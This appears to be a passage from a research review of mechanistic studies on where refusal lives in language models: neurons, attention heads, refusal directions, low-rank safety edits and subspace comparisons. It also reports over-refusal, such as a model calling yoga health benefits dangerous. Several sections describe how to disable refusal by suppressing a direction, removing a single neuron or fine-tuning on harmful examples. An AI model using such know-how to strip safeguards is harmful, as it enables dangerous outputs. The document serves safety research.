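Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) report in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* that refusal in seven chat models depended on individual neurons. In the four base models they checked, these neurons already largely separated harmful from harmless prompts. If alignment mostly strengthens and connects mechanisms formed during pretraining, the weights it changes can differ from the weights that refusal uses. Inspecting the alignment update would find the changed weights, whereas removing parts of the finished model would find the ones refusal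 uses.

Yu and colleagues then used their circuits to test whether it matters which neurons are trained. They gave the models safety training that could change only the circuit or only a random set of neurons of the same size. In the Llama model, average attack success over four runs fell from about 50% to 5.5% with the circuit and to 20.3% with random neurons. Training the circuit worked better, but training random neurons still achieved about two-thirds of the circuit's improvement in Llama, and between 60% and 80% in the other two models. A model can therefore learn to refuse through changes to neurons almost anywhere, which fits what Wang and Veitch found for truthfulness.

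Repeated runs of the search on the same model also found different circuits, with an average overlap (IoU) of only 0.26. The researchers interpret this as redundancy, with several circuits that can each produce refusal. A common core of neurons, joined by others that vary between runs, would fit the results better. If two circuits are the same size, an IoU of 0.26 means they share about 41% of their neurons, compared with less than 1% by chance. Removing one circuit also cut refusal rates to below 1%, whereas fully independent backups should have kept the model refusing.

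Li and colleagues cite work in which disabling a single attention head made harmful answers 16 times as frequent. But Wei and colleagues found that more than half of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B-chat carry enough information to tell harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. They isolated refusal better with their set-difference method than by removing the most accurate heads. So refusal does not necessarily depend on a head just because that head carries information about harm.

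In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) tried to explain the roles of heads and neurons together. They wrote 51 pairs of prompts that differ by a word or so, such as a request to make a bomb and a request to make a model. Some heads, mostly in the early and middle layers, paid much more attention to the changed word when it was harmful, and the researchers call these detection heads. Refusal heads and safety neurons are the attention heads and MLP neurons whose output, while the model is answering, points along the direction that separates refusals from helpful replies. In six chat models, disabling detection heads or safety neurons weakened the signal from the refusal heads, while disabling random heads or neurons barely weakened it.

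A swap experiment tested whether the signal passes from the detection heads to the refusal heads. Inserting the detection heads' output from the harmless prompt while the model processed the harmful one closed 19.5% to 34.6% of the gap in the refusal heads' signal in five models. The reverse swap produced 39.4% to 70.6% of the gap. So the path exists, but when a prompt is harmful, most of the signal can still reach the refusal heads by other routes. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the two figures were 0.7% and 18.2%, which suggests that this model detects harm more diffusely.

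When Chu and colleagues scaled up the weights of the heads and neurons they had found, the share of safe answers under an automated attack rose from 43.2% to 69.7% on average, and accuracy on four benchmarks fell by 1.7%. In five of the six models, refusals of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous also rose, by up to 17 percentage points. These heads and neurons therefore control how readily a model refuses, but only partly how well it distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones.

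### Where the levels of description conflict

These studies disagree about which components and layers matter. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) note in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* that one group of researchers locates safety neurons mainly in the MLPs and another mainly in attention. The transplant results point to MLPs, at least before adjusting for size, while the single-head result points to attention. The best transplants came from layers 8 to 11, but Chu and colleagues place detection in the early and middle layers and the production of refusals in the late layers.

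A signal that passes from heads to neurons and then to other heads would explain much of this, because breaking any link would stop the refusal. Each method would report a small region, and the regions would differ because each method searches among different units. Removal experiments find places where the signal is easy to interrupt. A transplant finds weights that can supply the signal when everything around them stays the same, which explains why the blocks in the Llama pair had so little effect on their own.

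The relay account fits less well with the claim that the region is small in total. Together, the heads, neurons and weights on which refusal depends form a larger and more scattered set than any single study describes. There is good evidence at every level that refusal is concentrated, but the experiments do not support concluding that refusal is stored in a small place because a small change is enough to alter it.

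### Whether different datasets lead to the same region

Li and colleagues tested stability with four published methods for finding a safety region. The first, from Wei and colleagues, scores weights with either SNIP, which is based on the loss, or Wanda, which multiplies the size of a weight by the typical size of its input. The second ranks neurons by how much removing them changes the model's internal state. The third ranks the entries of the two thin matrices in a LoRA update trained for safety. The fourth searches for a run of consecutive layers.

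For each method, the researchers assembled ten datasets of the same size, each covering many kinds of harm. One was the dataset from the method's original paper, and the other nine were samples from a single public collection. The table gives the ten-way IoU of the resulting regions.

| What the method ranks | Models tested | Overlap of all ten regions | After removing utility components |
|---|---|---|---|
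| Weights (SNIP) | 4 | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Weights (Wanda) | 4 | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Neurons | 4 | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| LoRA entries | 3 | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |
| Layers | 4 | could not reproduce | could not reproduce |

The second column of overlaps matters more because it applies the same idea as the set difference. Deleting the same utility components from all ten regions lowered the overlap every time, which can happen only if those components were more common across the regions than the ones that remained. Much of what stayed stable across datasets was therefore general utility components, while the components specific to safety varied more.

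The high overlaps for Wanda need the same caution. One of the two factors in a Wanda score is the size of the weight, which is the same for every dataset, so even two datasets about gardening would produce similar lists. SNIP depends more on the data and gives lower overlaps, even though the datasets differed mainly in their requests and the answers were nearly uniform refusals.

The lowest figure, 0.01 for a Mistral model, is probably the least informative. Different pairs of LoRA matrices can have the same product, just as 12 is both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6. Two training runs could therefore make the same change to the model and still share few large entries in the matrices that the method ranks.

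Li and colleagues reproduced the first stage of the layer method but not the second. The first stage compares activations for harmful and harmless prompts, and with all ten harmful datasets, the two kinds of prompt began to separate in the middle layers. The second stage is meant to find where the safety layers end by scaling candidate layers up or down and counting how many harmless requests the model then refuses. The researchers could not reproduce the published counts. With two other sets of harmless prompts, the endpoint moved, and Llama 2 showed several peaks instead of the single peak the method relies on. The separation in the middle layers is therefore a stable finding, but it shows where the model recognizes harm, and the exact boundaries of a refusal region are not stable.

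The overlap can appear stable when the datasets are similar. For the neuron method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the researchers added datasets one at a time and measured how much the overlap shrank. When they started with the original dataset and then added the nine samples from the common collection, the last addition lowered the overlap by only 3.3%, so it appeared nearly stable. When they reversed the order, adding the original dataset last lowered the overlap by 23.7%.

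The results of Chu and colleagues show the same effect, but with high overlaps. They report 0.79 to 0.97 for refusal heads and 0.72 to 0.91 for safety neurons, much higher than anything Li and colleagues found after removing utility components. But they compared random samples that each contained 80% of the same 51 prompt pairs, and the prompts in two such samples already have an expected overlap of about 0.67. The high overlaps therefore show that the method's results change little when a few prompts are removed, which is a much weaker finding than agreement between independent datasets.

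Li and colleagues ran an even stricter test, using datasets that each cover a single kind of harm. For the weight scores, the topics were cybercrime, drugs, national security, human trafficking and violence. Regions overlapped more when the two topics were closer in meaning, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. Five topics make only ten pairs, so the weaker correlations could be due to chance. For the neuron method, with twelve topics, the correlations were weak (0.12 to 0.28), although the overlaps again varied more than with mixed datasets. At least for the weight scores, some of the "safety region" seems to reflect the subject of the requests.

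The neurons linked to refusal also vary by language. Liang and colleagues looked for safety neurons, which they defined as MLP neurons that respond very differently to harmful and harmless queries, separately in eight languages. The sets for widely used languages overlapped more with each other than the sets for languages with less training data overlapped with any other set. Refusal was also uneven across languages, with Llama-3.2-1B giving unsafe answers to 6 of 313 harmful prompts in English and to 179 in Bengali. But amplifying the English neurons reduced harmful answers in other languages too, so the sets are somewhat related.

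The same researchers' results give a reason not to judge a region by the success of an edit. They designed a small change to the safety neurons that cut unsafe answers in Llama-3.2-1B from 28.3% to 17.5% across languages. When they used the same procedure on neurons chosen by another group's method, the rate fell to 14.9%.

### How much instability the overlaps imply

The overlap among ten sets of weights can be low even when the sets share most of their weights. Suppose ten sets of 100 weights have 80 in common, and each adds 20 that no other set contains. Together they contain 80 + 200 = 280 weights, so the overlap is 80/280, or 0.29. Li and colleagues found this overlap for SNIP on Llama-2-7B-chat in one setting. It is compatible with a core that makes up 80% of every region, but also with a core of only 31% if most of the other weights appear in nine of the ten sets. After utility weights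 were removed, the overlap in the same setting was 0.18, which allows a core of between about 20% and 69% if the trimmed sets are still of similar size. Either way, the regions have far more in common than random sets would.

Refusal could have a definite basis even if the identified region changes, because interchangeable groups of weights would produce the same instability. Li and colleagues also raise the simpler possibility that the region is real but has no sharp boundary. They present their results as a test of the methods' consistency and do not claim to refute the removal experiments. Their study compares lists of components and does not measure behavior, so it cannot show whether removing the weights common to all ten lists would disable refusal. The obvious next experiment would be to remove only those weights and compare the effect with that of removing a random set of the same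 size.

For anyone who wants to use a safety region, its instability matters more than the cause. A developer who freezes the weights found with questions about drugs may leave unfrozen some that a cybercrime dataset would have found, and published attempts to protect refusal by freezing such regions have had conflicting results. Copying the region into another model has the same problem, and blocks of weights from an aligned model can also do little without the other blocks. If the missing weights are backups, the developer needs all of them, but a list from one dataset does not include them.

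## Whether refusal depends on a few directions

Refusal could depend on very few directions in the residual stream without being localized in a small, fixed group of weights, because weights in every layer can contribute to the same direction.

### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues looked for such a direction by comparing averages. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the format markers after each instruction, where the model is about to begin its answer. For every layer and marker, they subtracted the average activation on harmless prompts from that on harmful ones. If the averages were (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones, the difference would be (4, 0), so the averages would differ only along the first axis. From these differences they chose as the refusal direction the one that controlled refusal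 best on a separate set of prompts without changing other behavior much.

The 13 models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Suppressing the direction largely disabled refusal on 100 harmful instructions, nearly all of which the models had refused before. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. One Gemma model, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, replied that such information could be dangerous. With the direction suppressed, the Llama 2 models still refused many harmful requests if their standard safety instructions came before the conversation, so refusal may not depend entirely on this direction.

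A single direction in the residual stream can come from several components. The stream entering layer 11, counting from zero, contains contributions from 23 components, the embedding plus the attention and MLP components of the 11 earlier layers. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) finds that steering the outputs of only some of these components has the same effect as steering the stream.

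### Turning a direction into a change of weights

Several matrices in every layer write their output to the residual stream, so changing them can build a push along a direction permanently into the model. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, used this to strengthen refusal. Their method, Rank-One Safety Injection, takes a direction from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and then changes every matrix W that writes to the stream:

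W′ = W + α s w̄ᵀ

Here s is the safety direction, scaled to length one, w̄ is the average of the rows of W, and α sets the strength. Since s has one number for each entry of the residual stream and w̄ has one for each input of W, the product s w̄ᵀ has the same shape as W. Each of its columns is a multiple of s, so its rank is 1.

Suppose W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 0), s is (1, 0) and α is 0.1. The average row is (2, 1), so the edit adds (0.2, 0.1) to the first row and nothing to the second. For the input (1, 1), the output changes from (3, 3) to (3.3, 3). In general, the edit adds a multiple of s to the output, and that multiple is α times the average entry of the original output.

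The formula does not depend on whether a prompt is harmful. The average output can be negative for some inputs, which would push the stream away from refusal. If the edited model still answers ordinary questions, the rest of the network must be distinguishing them from harmful prompts. Presumably, harmful prompts already bring the model close to refusing, so a small push is enough to make it refuse.

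The table shows five of the nine aligned models tested, with the share of 550 harmful instructions each refused and the share of 512 everyday instructions each answered.

| Model | Harmful refused, before → after | Everyday answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 81.3% → 99.5% | 99.6% → 97.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 79.5% → 92.7% | 99.2% → 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 90.4% → 99.3% | 98.6% → 91.4% |
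| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.8% → 100.0% | 100.0% → 99.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 98.2% → 99.1% | 99.6% → 99.6% |

All nine models refused harmful requests more often. Seven also complied with everyday requests less often, and the smallest model's compliance fell the most. The everyday requests came from Alpaca, where few prompts sound dangerous, so this was an easy test of over-refusal. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

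The edit also worked on models deliberately fine-tuned not to refuse, but only reliably when the researchers first brought out a refusal signal. To do this, they used a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that told the model to reject harmful requests. They computed the direction with that prompt in place, then removed the prompt for the test. In one model based on Qwen2.5-3B, this raised the share of safe responses from 50.0% to 86.0%. A direction computed without the prompt lowered the share to 33.6%.

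A rank-one update takes few numbers to define, but it can change every entry of a weight matrix. In the two models tested, editing only the layer that supplied the direction helped modestly, and refusal leveled off once the edits covered about 30% to 40% of the layers. A region can therefore span few directions but include many weights, which makes the result hard to compare with the 3% of weights that Wei and colleagues found.

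### More than one refusal direction

A model can have more than one direction that controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used training to search for directions that raise refusal when added and lower it when suppressed. In all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of such directions with up to five dimensions. A cone contains every mixture of a few basic directions in positive amounts. The weakest directions in a cone worked less well as its dimension grew.

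The basic directions of a cone are perpendicular, but this did not make them independent. Suppressing one direction also weakened a perpendicular one in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. The researchers therefore also required that suppressing either direction leave the other's presence in the activations unchanged at every layer. They still found several directions that affected refusal much more than random ones did, though each new direction generally had a weaker effect than the last.

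Because this search trains directions to produce an effect, it can find ways to control a model that the model doesn't normally use. Wang and Veitch found the same weakness in work on truthfulness. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed it by showing that text added to a prompt can reduce the activation along one of their independent directions, so ordinary inputs can at least affect that direction.

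In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied eleven categories of refusal, including hate speech, help with crime, unqualified professional advice, questions too incomplete to answer, requests beyond the model's abilities, questions that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that it wrongly declines. For each category, they computed a direction without training, by comparing averages for 32 prompts that call for refusal (or, for the wrongly declined requests, trigger it by mistake) with averages for 32 harmless ones.

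They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to 0. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to those for refusals due to missing information or ability. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also finds, using 213 matched sets of prompts, that the activations for safety refusals and for refusals due to lack of knowledge were less similar to each other at every layer than the activations for their matched controls.

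A cosine of about 0.5 could mean that the directions have a large part in common, but it could also come from the method. The researchers computed ten of the eleven directions by subtracting the average for the same harmless prompts. If the averages for two categories are as far from each other as each is from the harmless average, the three points form a triangle with 60-degree angles, and the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. Two categories with nothing in common could therefore get a cosine of 0.5 because the researchers measured both from the same starting point.

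Steering gives better evidence that the directions have a common part. Joad and colleagues assembled 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each, which made its accuracy 50%. They added each of the eleven directions to the activations of three models, and accuracy always stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%. Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones, whichever direction they added.

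At that strength, a model refuses almost everything, which alone would make eleven different directions look alike. The results for weaker steering are more informative. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts still rose together, although the directions for incomplete or unsupported requests generally needed somewhat more strength. The wording of the refusals differed between directions. One direction produced refusals stressing that the model isn't human, another produced short expressions of confusion, and others produced moral judgments or warnings about the law.

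### A shared core with specialized features

To explain this pattern, Joad and colleagues propose that each direction combines a core that all refusals share with features specific to the category. In symbols, the direction for category i is

rᵢ = c + sᵢ,

where c is the shared core and sᵢ is the specific part. Adding any rᵢ also adds c, which makes the model refuse, while sᵢ affects how it phrases the refusal.

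They tested this on sparse autoencoder features. For each category, they ranked features by how much more often each was active on correctly refused prompts than on correctly answered ones. A small group ranked high across categories, and a larger group, including features linked to legal disclaimers, ranked high in only one or a few. A direction built from a category's top ten features again raised both kinds of refusal together. Random features had a much weaker and less regular effect.

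The suppression results fit this account less well. Suppressing the direction for a single category usually left most refusals in place in a pool of prompts from all eleven categories. Suppressing a direction computed from a mixture of all the categories removed between 69.5% and 87.1% of them. This suggests that refusals share a component that no single category captures well. But when the researchers tested categories separately, suppressing the general safety direction alone removed most safety refusals, while in the mixed pool it removed no more than 14.1% of refusals. These two results are hard to reconcile, because six of the eleven categories concern safety or content policy.

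The features come from the token just before the answer, where the shared core may represent the coming refusal more than the reason for it. Some shared features seemed to concern harm in one dataset and the model's own limits in another, which would make sense if they mostly represent the decision to refuse.

### Separating true refusals from false ones

If every refusal direction contains the same core, subtracting that core should leave a more specific direction. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, tried this with false refusals, such as declining to explain how to kill a Python process. They computed a refusal direction from harmful requests and a false-refusal direction from harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the two overlapped heavily. In Llama-2-7B-chat, suppressing the false-refusal direction also raised compliance with harmful requests from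 2.3% to 46.1%.

The researchers then used projection to remove the part of the false-refusal direction that lay along the true-refusal direction. Suppressing only the remainder left compliance with harmful requests at 3.1%, while compliance with harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 14.8% to 65.6%. In four other models, from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, compliance with these harmless requests rose by 13 to 26 percentage points, and knowledge scores changed by less than one point. The separation was not perfect, since compliance with harmful requests rose from 3.1% to 6.1% in Llama-3-8B.

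So refusal has more than one control. Steering along an unfiltered direction raises or lowers refusal of all requests, because the direction includes the core. Once researchers remove the core from the direction, they can use it to change how well the model tells dangerous requests from those that only sound dangerous. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that, in the activations studied, wrongly refused requests lie among requests the model answers, while correctly refused ones form a clearly separate group. This is a reason to treat false refusals separately.

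### Restoring refusal with one example

The studies so far change activations, or change weights based on activations. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, examined the weight changes that training on refusals would make. They fine-tuned models until the models answered harmful requests, then trained them for ten passes on a single safety example, a seven-word question about bypassing security checks with a nine-word refusal. The table gives attack success rates on 330 harmful prompts.

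| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

All three models ended below their original rates. When the fine-tuning data combined school mathematics with 100 harmful examples, the safety example again returned the attack success rate to its original level or lower, and mathematics accuracy fell by no more than 0.1 points. The size of the reduction depended on the safety example. In a Llama 2 model with an attack success rate of 95.2%, three general refusals lowered the rate to 0.3% or less, but a refusal about malware lowered it only to 16.4%.

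To explain why one example is enough, Zhang and colleagues examined the safety gradient, which is the gradient of the loss on a refusal. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction. The researchers decomposed this gradient with singular value decomposition (SVD) and measured how much of its squared length lies along the strongest directions.

| Strongest directions kept | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
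|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 85% | 88% | 90% |
| 20 | 86% | 92% | 94% | 95% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Twenty directions is a very small share of the thousands in these matrices, but a short example produces a low-rank gradient whatever its topic. Each token adds a rank-one piece to a matrix's gradient, so the gradient from a 40-token example has at most 40 directions. The small remainder beyond 100 directions must come from longer examples, several examples together or rounding errors. Showing that the low rank is specific to safety would require comparing the spectrum with that of equally short examples about cooking or algebra.

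A batch of many examples does not have this limit. Zhang and colleagues compared the gradients of three single examples with the average gradient over their set of 256 and found subspace overlaps between 0.75 and 0.94. This suggests that one example approximates the whole batch, but the overlaps are hard to judge without knowing what overlap to expect by chance. The refusals in the batch also came from a single model and were probably worded similarly. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) links repetitive openings to low-dimensional refusal.

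The researchers also tested behavior directly, which avoids some of these problems. Changing the weights along only the 20 strongest directions of the safety gradient restored safety to its level before the harmful fine-tuning. They conclude that safety has an "intrinsic dimension" below 20. The limit of 20 applies to each weight matrix separately, however. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with seven such matrices in each, so the full update could use up to 4,480 directions.

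They also prove that, under certain conditions, the number of training steps needed depends on the rank and not on the number of weights. The proof assumes that the relevant curvature of the loss is low-rank but doesn't show it, so it explains fast recovery only if the assumption is true.

A single example of refusing a request about security checks also restored refusals of requests about fraud and drugs. That example could not have taught the fine-tuned models that those other requests are harmful, so they must still have been able to recognize this, and the example must have reconnected that recognition to refusal. The models may also have become more likely to refuse anything that sounds dangerous, but the main results do not measure this.

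### What a low-dimensional switch leaves out

Finding one direction that controls refusal does not show how many dimensions a model uses to decide whether to refuse. Suppose a model computes 1,000 different signs of harm, spread over all its layers, and refuses when their weighted sum passes a threshold. The sum is a single number, so one direction can represent it. Removing that direction would end refusal, and strengthening it would make the model refuse more, but the model would still compute all 1,000 signs. Any yes-or-no decision could depend on a single direction in this way.

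Zhao and colleagues, who distinguished harm recognition from refusal in the activations, also found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed their internal representation of harmfulness. They found that some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal) weaken the refusal signal without changing that representation, and that a model can represent a request as harmless and still refuse it. The yoga reply shows why a model's stated reason is weak evidence of what it recognized.

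*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that a model needs better safety data if it no longer recognizes harm, but needs the link between recognition and refusal repaired if it recognizes harm and still complies.

A single direction can control refusal in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, but many weights help produce the refusal signal. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, traced which components write this signal at the point where the answer begins. The strongest attention head supplied 11.7% of the effect attributed to heads, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. MLPs contributed 38% of the total signal.

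The same study also tested how much of the model's moral knowledge influences refusal, using 42 pairs of closely matched requests that lead to opposite moral judgments. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one request to the other, but only within a subspace linked to moral content, and measured how much of the full effect this produced. Copying one direction of this subspace produced almost none of the effect on either moral judgment or refusal. Copying 16 directions produced 66% of the effect on moral judgment but only 24% of the effect on refusal. A single harm direction produced 33% of the effect on refusal. Refusal in this model seems to depend on a narrow harm signal and to use little of the broader moral knowledge. Suppressing the refusal direction lowered the model's accuracy on moral judgments only from 75% to 73%.

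This evidence is limited because OLMo 3 refused only about 17% of even the most clearly ill-intentioned requests in one of the study's tests, and the confidence interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, copying moral content produced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment. Suppressing refusal in that model also lowered accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60%, while random directions had almost no effect. So even when one direction controls refusal, it may also affect other abilities, such as moral judgment, and six multiple-choice tests of general ability could easily miss the damage.

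A model can also process hazardous content with little activity along the refusal direction. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two models questions about biological, chemical and computer hazards, either in open form or as multiple choice. Llama-3.1-8B often refused the open questions but almost never refused the same questions as multiple choice. On the open questions it usually refused, its activations had a cosine of about 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction, compared with less than 0.04 on the multiple-choice versions and 0.03 on harmless prompts. The pattern was much weaker in Qwen3-8B. Activity along the refusal direction therefore reflects whether the model is about to refuse, which depends partly on the format, and does not reliably measure how hazardous the content is.

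Harm recognition may also be low-dimensional, since Zhao and colleagues found a single direction for harmfulness too. But that direction could be another summary of many signals. Evidence that a few directions control refusal can't settle this question, and it provides little evidence about harmlessness in answers that don't involve refusing. A model could also stop refusing even if a developer kept the refusal direction intact during later training, because the training could weaken the harm signals that activate it.

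## Whether safety training uses directions of its own

A few directions can control refusal in a finished model even if other kinds of training change the same directions. Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether safety training uses directions of its own in four experiments on five models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 1B, and the versions of Qwen 2.5 with about 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

### Keeping the part of an update inside the alignment subspace

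The researchers started from the alignment update. For each weight matrix, they used SVD to find the k output directions in which this update is strongest. With these directions as the columns of U, the projection P = UUᵀ picks out the part of any other update that lies in the alignment subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned model, with weights W, on a new task. From the task update Δ they could build two models:

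- W + PΔ keeps only the part of the update inside the alignment subspace.
- W + (I − P)Δ keeps only the part outside it.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained separately on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 harmful questions with harmful answers, and kept the part of each weight update that lay inside the subspace. They measured utility as accuracy on GSM8K, and had GPT-4o-mini rate answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. A subspace specific to safety should contain much of the update from the harmful data and little of the update from the mathematics data.

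The alignment subspace contained about the same share of both. That share grew in proportion to k, as it did for two random controls. One control used k directions chosen at random from all those in the alignment update's SVD, and the other used directions from a random matrix.

The effects on behavior did depend on the choice of directions. The table gives results for keeping either the strongest quarter of the alignment update's directions or a random quarter from the same SVD.

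| Model | Accuracy, before → after full update | Strongest quarter | Random quarter | Harmfulness, before → after full update | Strongest quarter | Random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 47% → 61% | 53% | 50% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61% → 72% | 64% | 63% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74% → 81% | 74% | 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 |
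| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% → 36% | 21% | 16% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% → 30% | 24% | 23% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

Changes along the strongest alignment directions affected harmfulness more than changes along the random directions in all five models, and affected mathematical performance more in four. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that changes along these alignment directions strongly affect behavior on any task, and that safety is entangled with general learning.

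It is less clear from the table whether the two tasks benefit equally. In Llama 2 7B, the strongest quarter preserved 36% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 10% for the random quarter. For mathematics, the figures were 40% and 30%. The strongest quarter's advantage was therefore larger for harmfulness, as it was in the two larger Qwen models, but in Llama 3.2 1B it was larger for mathematics.

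Many of these gaps are too small to interpret. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so an accuracy score has a sampling error of about one percentage point, which is as large as the gap between the strongest and random directions in three of the models. The results rule out a subspace that affects only harmfulness, but not one that affects harmfulness somewhat more than mathematics.

### Removing the part inside the alignment subspace

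In the second experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues trained each model on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update inside the alignment subspace. The aim was to keep what the model learned from the mathematics problems and discard what it learned from the harmful examples, which is closer to what a developer would want.

Harmfulness and mathematics accuracy both fell as the researchers removed more directions. Removing the strongest alignment directions lowered accuracy faster than removing random ones, but reduced harmfulness at a similar rate. The alignment subspace was therefore a worse choice than a random one for filtering out harm.

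The researchers also kept only the part of this mixed update inside each subspace, and the hint from Llama 2 7B disappeared. With a quarter of the directions, that model's harmfulness was 1.91 whether the directions came from the alignment update or from either control. In Llama 3.2 1B, harmfulness was 2.90 in all three cases. Its accuracy in mathematics was 20% with the alignment directions and 16% with the random ones, so if anything, the alignment subspace was more useful for mathematics.

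General damage is unlikely to explain these results. In the two smaller Qwen models, MMLU scores stayed within about a point across all the projections. Refusals of the harmless prompts in XSTest stayed between 3% and 6%, so the models had not become safer by refusing everything.

The Qwen models are a weak test of safety, however, because their harmfulness scores changed so little. Training on the mixture raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 1.30 to only 1.96 on the five-point scale. Its base version scored 1.90, so alignment had lowered the score by only 0.6 points, and the alignment update may contain little that affects these scores. Llama 2 7B is a better test because alignment lowered its score from 4.27 to 1.74, and training on the mixture raised it to 3.08.

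### Comparing the updates with each other

The strongest directions of the alignment update might be the wrong ones to examine, so the third experiment compared the alignment, mathematics and harmful fine-tuning updates directly. For each update, the researchers took the smallest set of output directions that holds a chosen share of the update's squared length. They then computed the subspace overlap between each pair of updates, and repeated this for a range of shares.

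All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, and the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should overlap most, because one installs refusal and the other removes it. Their overlap was not the largest in any layer of any of the five models.

In the first experiment, the alignment subspace held no more of a task update than a random subspace did. That result is compatible with the third experiment's if the updates share a few strong directions but most of their squared length is spread thinly over many others. The first measure covers the whole update, while the third experiment's result can depend mainly on the update's strongest part.

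Differences in training setup can explain the ranking without any appeal to safety. The mathematics and harmful updates started from the same aligned model, and the researchers trained both for one pass with the same settings. The alignment update came from Meta's or Alibaba's much longer training, which started from the base model. Two short runs from the same starting point may resemble each other whatever data they use. The overlap expected by chance can also differ between pairs, so a pair with higher raw overlap does not always exceed chance by more.

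In these comparisons, the researchers describe the alignment update as reversed (multiplied by −1), so that it points toward the unaligned model. But subspace overlap, like squared length, ignores sign, so it can't distinguish training that undoes refusal from training that strengthens it.

### Whether the alignment update is the right reference

The alignment update improves mathematical ability as well as increasing refusal. Alignment raised GSM8K accuracy from 5% to 20% in Llama 2 7B and from 21% to 47% in the smallest Qwen model. The main experiments measure utility only by mathematics, so some overlap between the alignment and utility directions was to be expected. A task on which alignment barely changed performance would better test whether safety training uses directions of its own.

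Ponkshe and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and made a second reference, a safety-only update, by fine-tuning the base versions of the two Llama models on question-and-answer pairs that annotators had marked as safe. When they repeated the experiments with this update, the strongest directions again increased both mathematics accuracy and harmfulness. When they compared the updates directly, the mathematics and safety updates overlapped most, far more than the harmful and safety updates did.

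The harmful and safety data came from the same collection, and the researchers used the same settings for all the updates, yet the safety updates were less similar to the harmful updates than to the mathematics updates. This result answers the objection about different training recipes better than the main comparison does.

But the safety-only training did little to make the models safe. Harmfulness fell from 4.13 to 3.41 in Llama 3.2 1B and from 4.27 to 3.54 in Llama 2 7B, which is still in the upper half of the scale. Harmful fine-tuning then raised it by only 0.38 and 0.30 points. A safe answer in the training data need not be a refusal, and much of the update may have taught the base models how to answer questions. Because the update taught so little refusal, a refusal subspace would be hard to find in it.

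The same pattern appeared in a Llama 3.2 1B model whose safety training used DPO on preference pairs. Applying the projections to one layer at a time, in ten layers of the smallest Qwen model, also gave this pattern, and none of those layers separated harmfulness from mathematics.

### Comparing activations

In the fourth experiment, the researchers looked for a safety subspace in the activations. They gave the models 5,000 mathematics problems, 5,000 harmful requests and 5,000 prompts from a dataset of toxic statements. They recorded the activations at the last token each model generated and compared the main directions for each set. The directions for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics.

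Subspace overlap doesn't measure position, so this is compatible with the many studies that find harmful and harmless prompts in different places. Suppose harmful prompts all produce a value near 3 along some axis and harmless prompts a value near −3. Both sets span the same axis, so their overlap is 1, even though the sign is enough to tell them apart. Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal direction from this kind of difference between averages.

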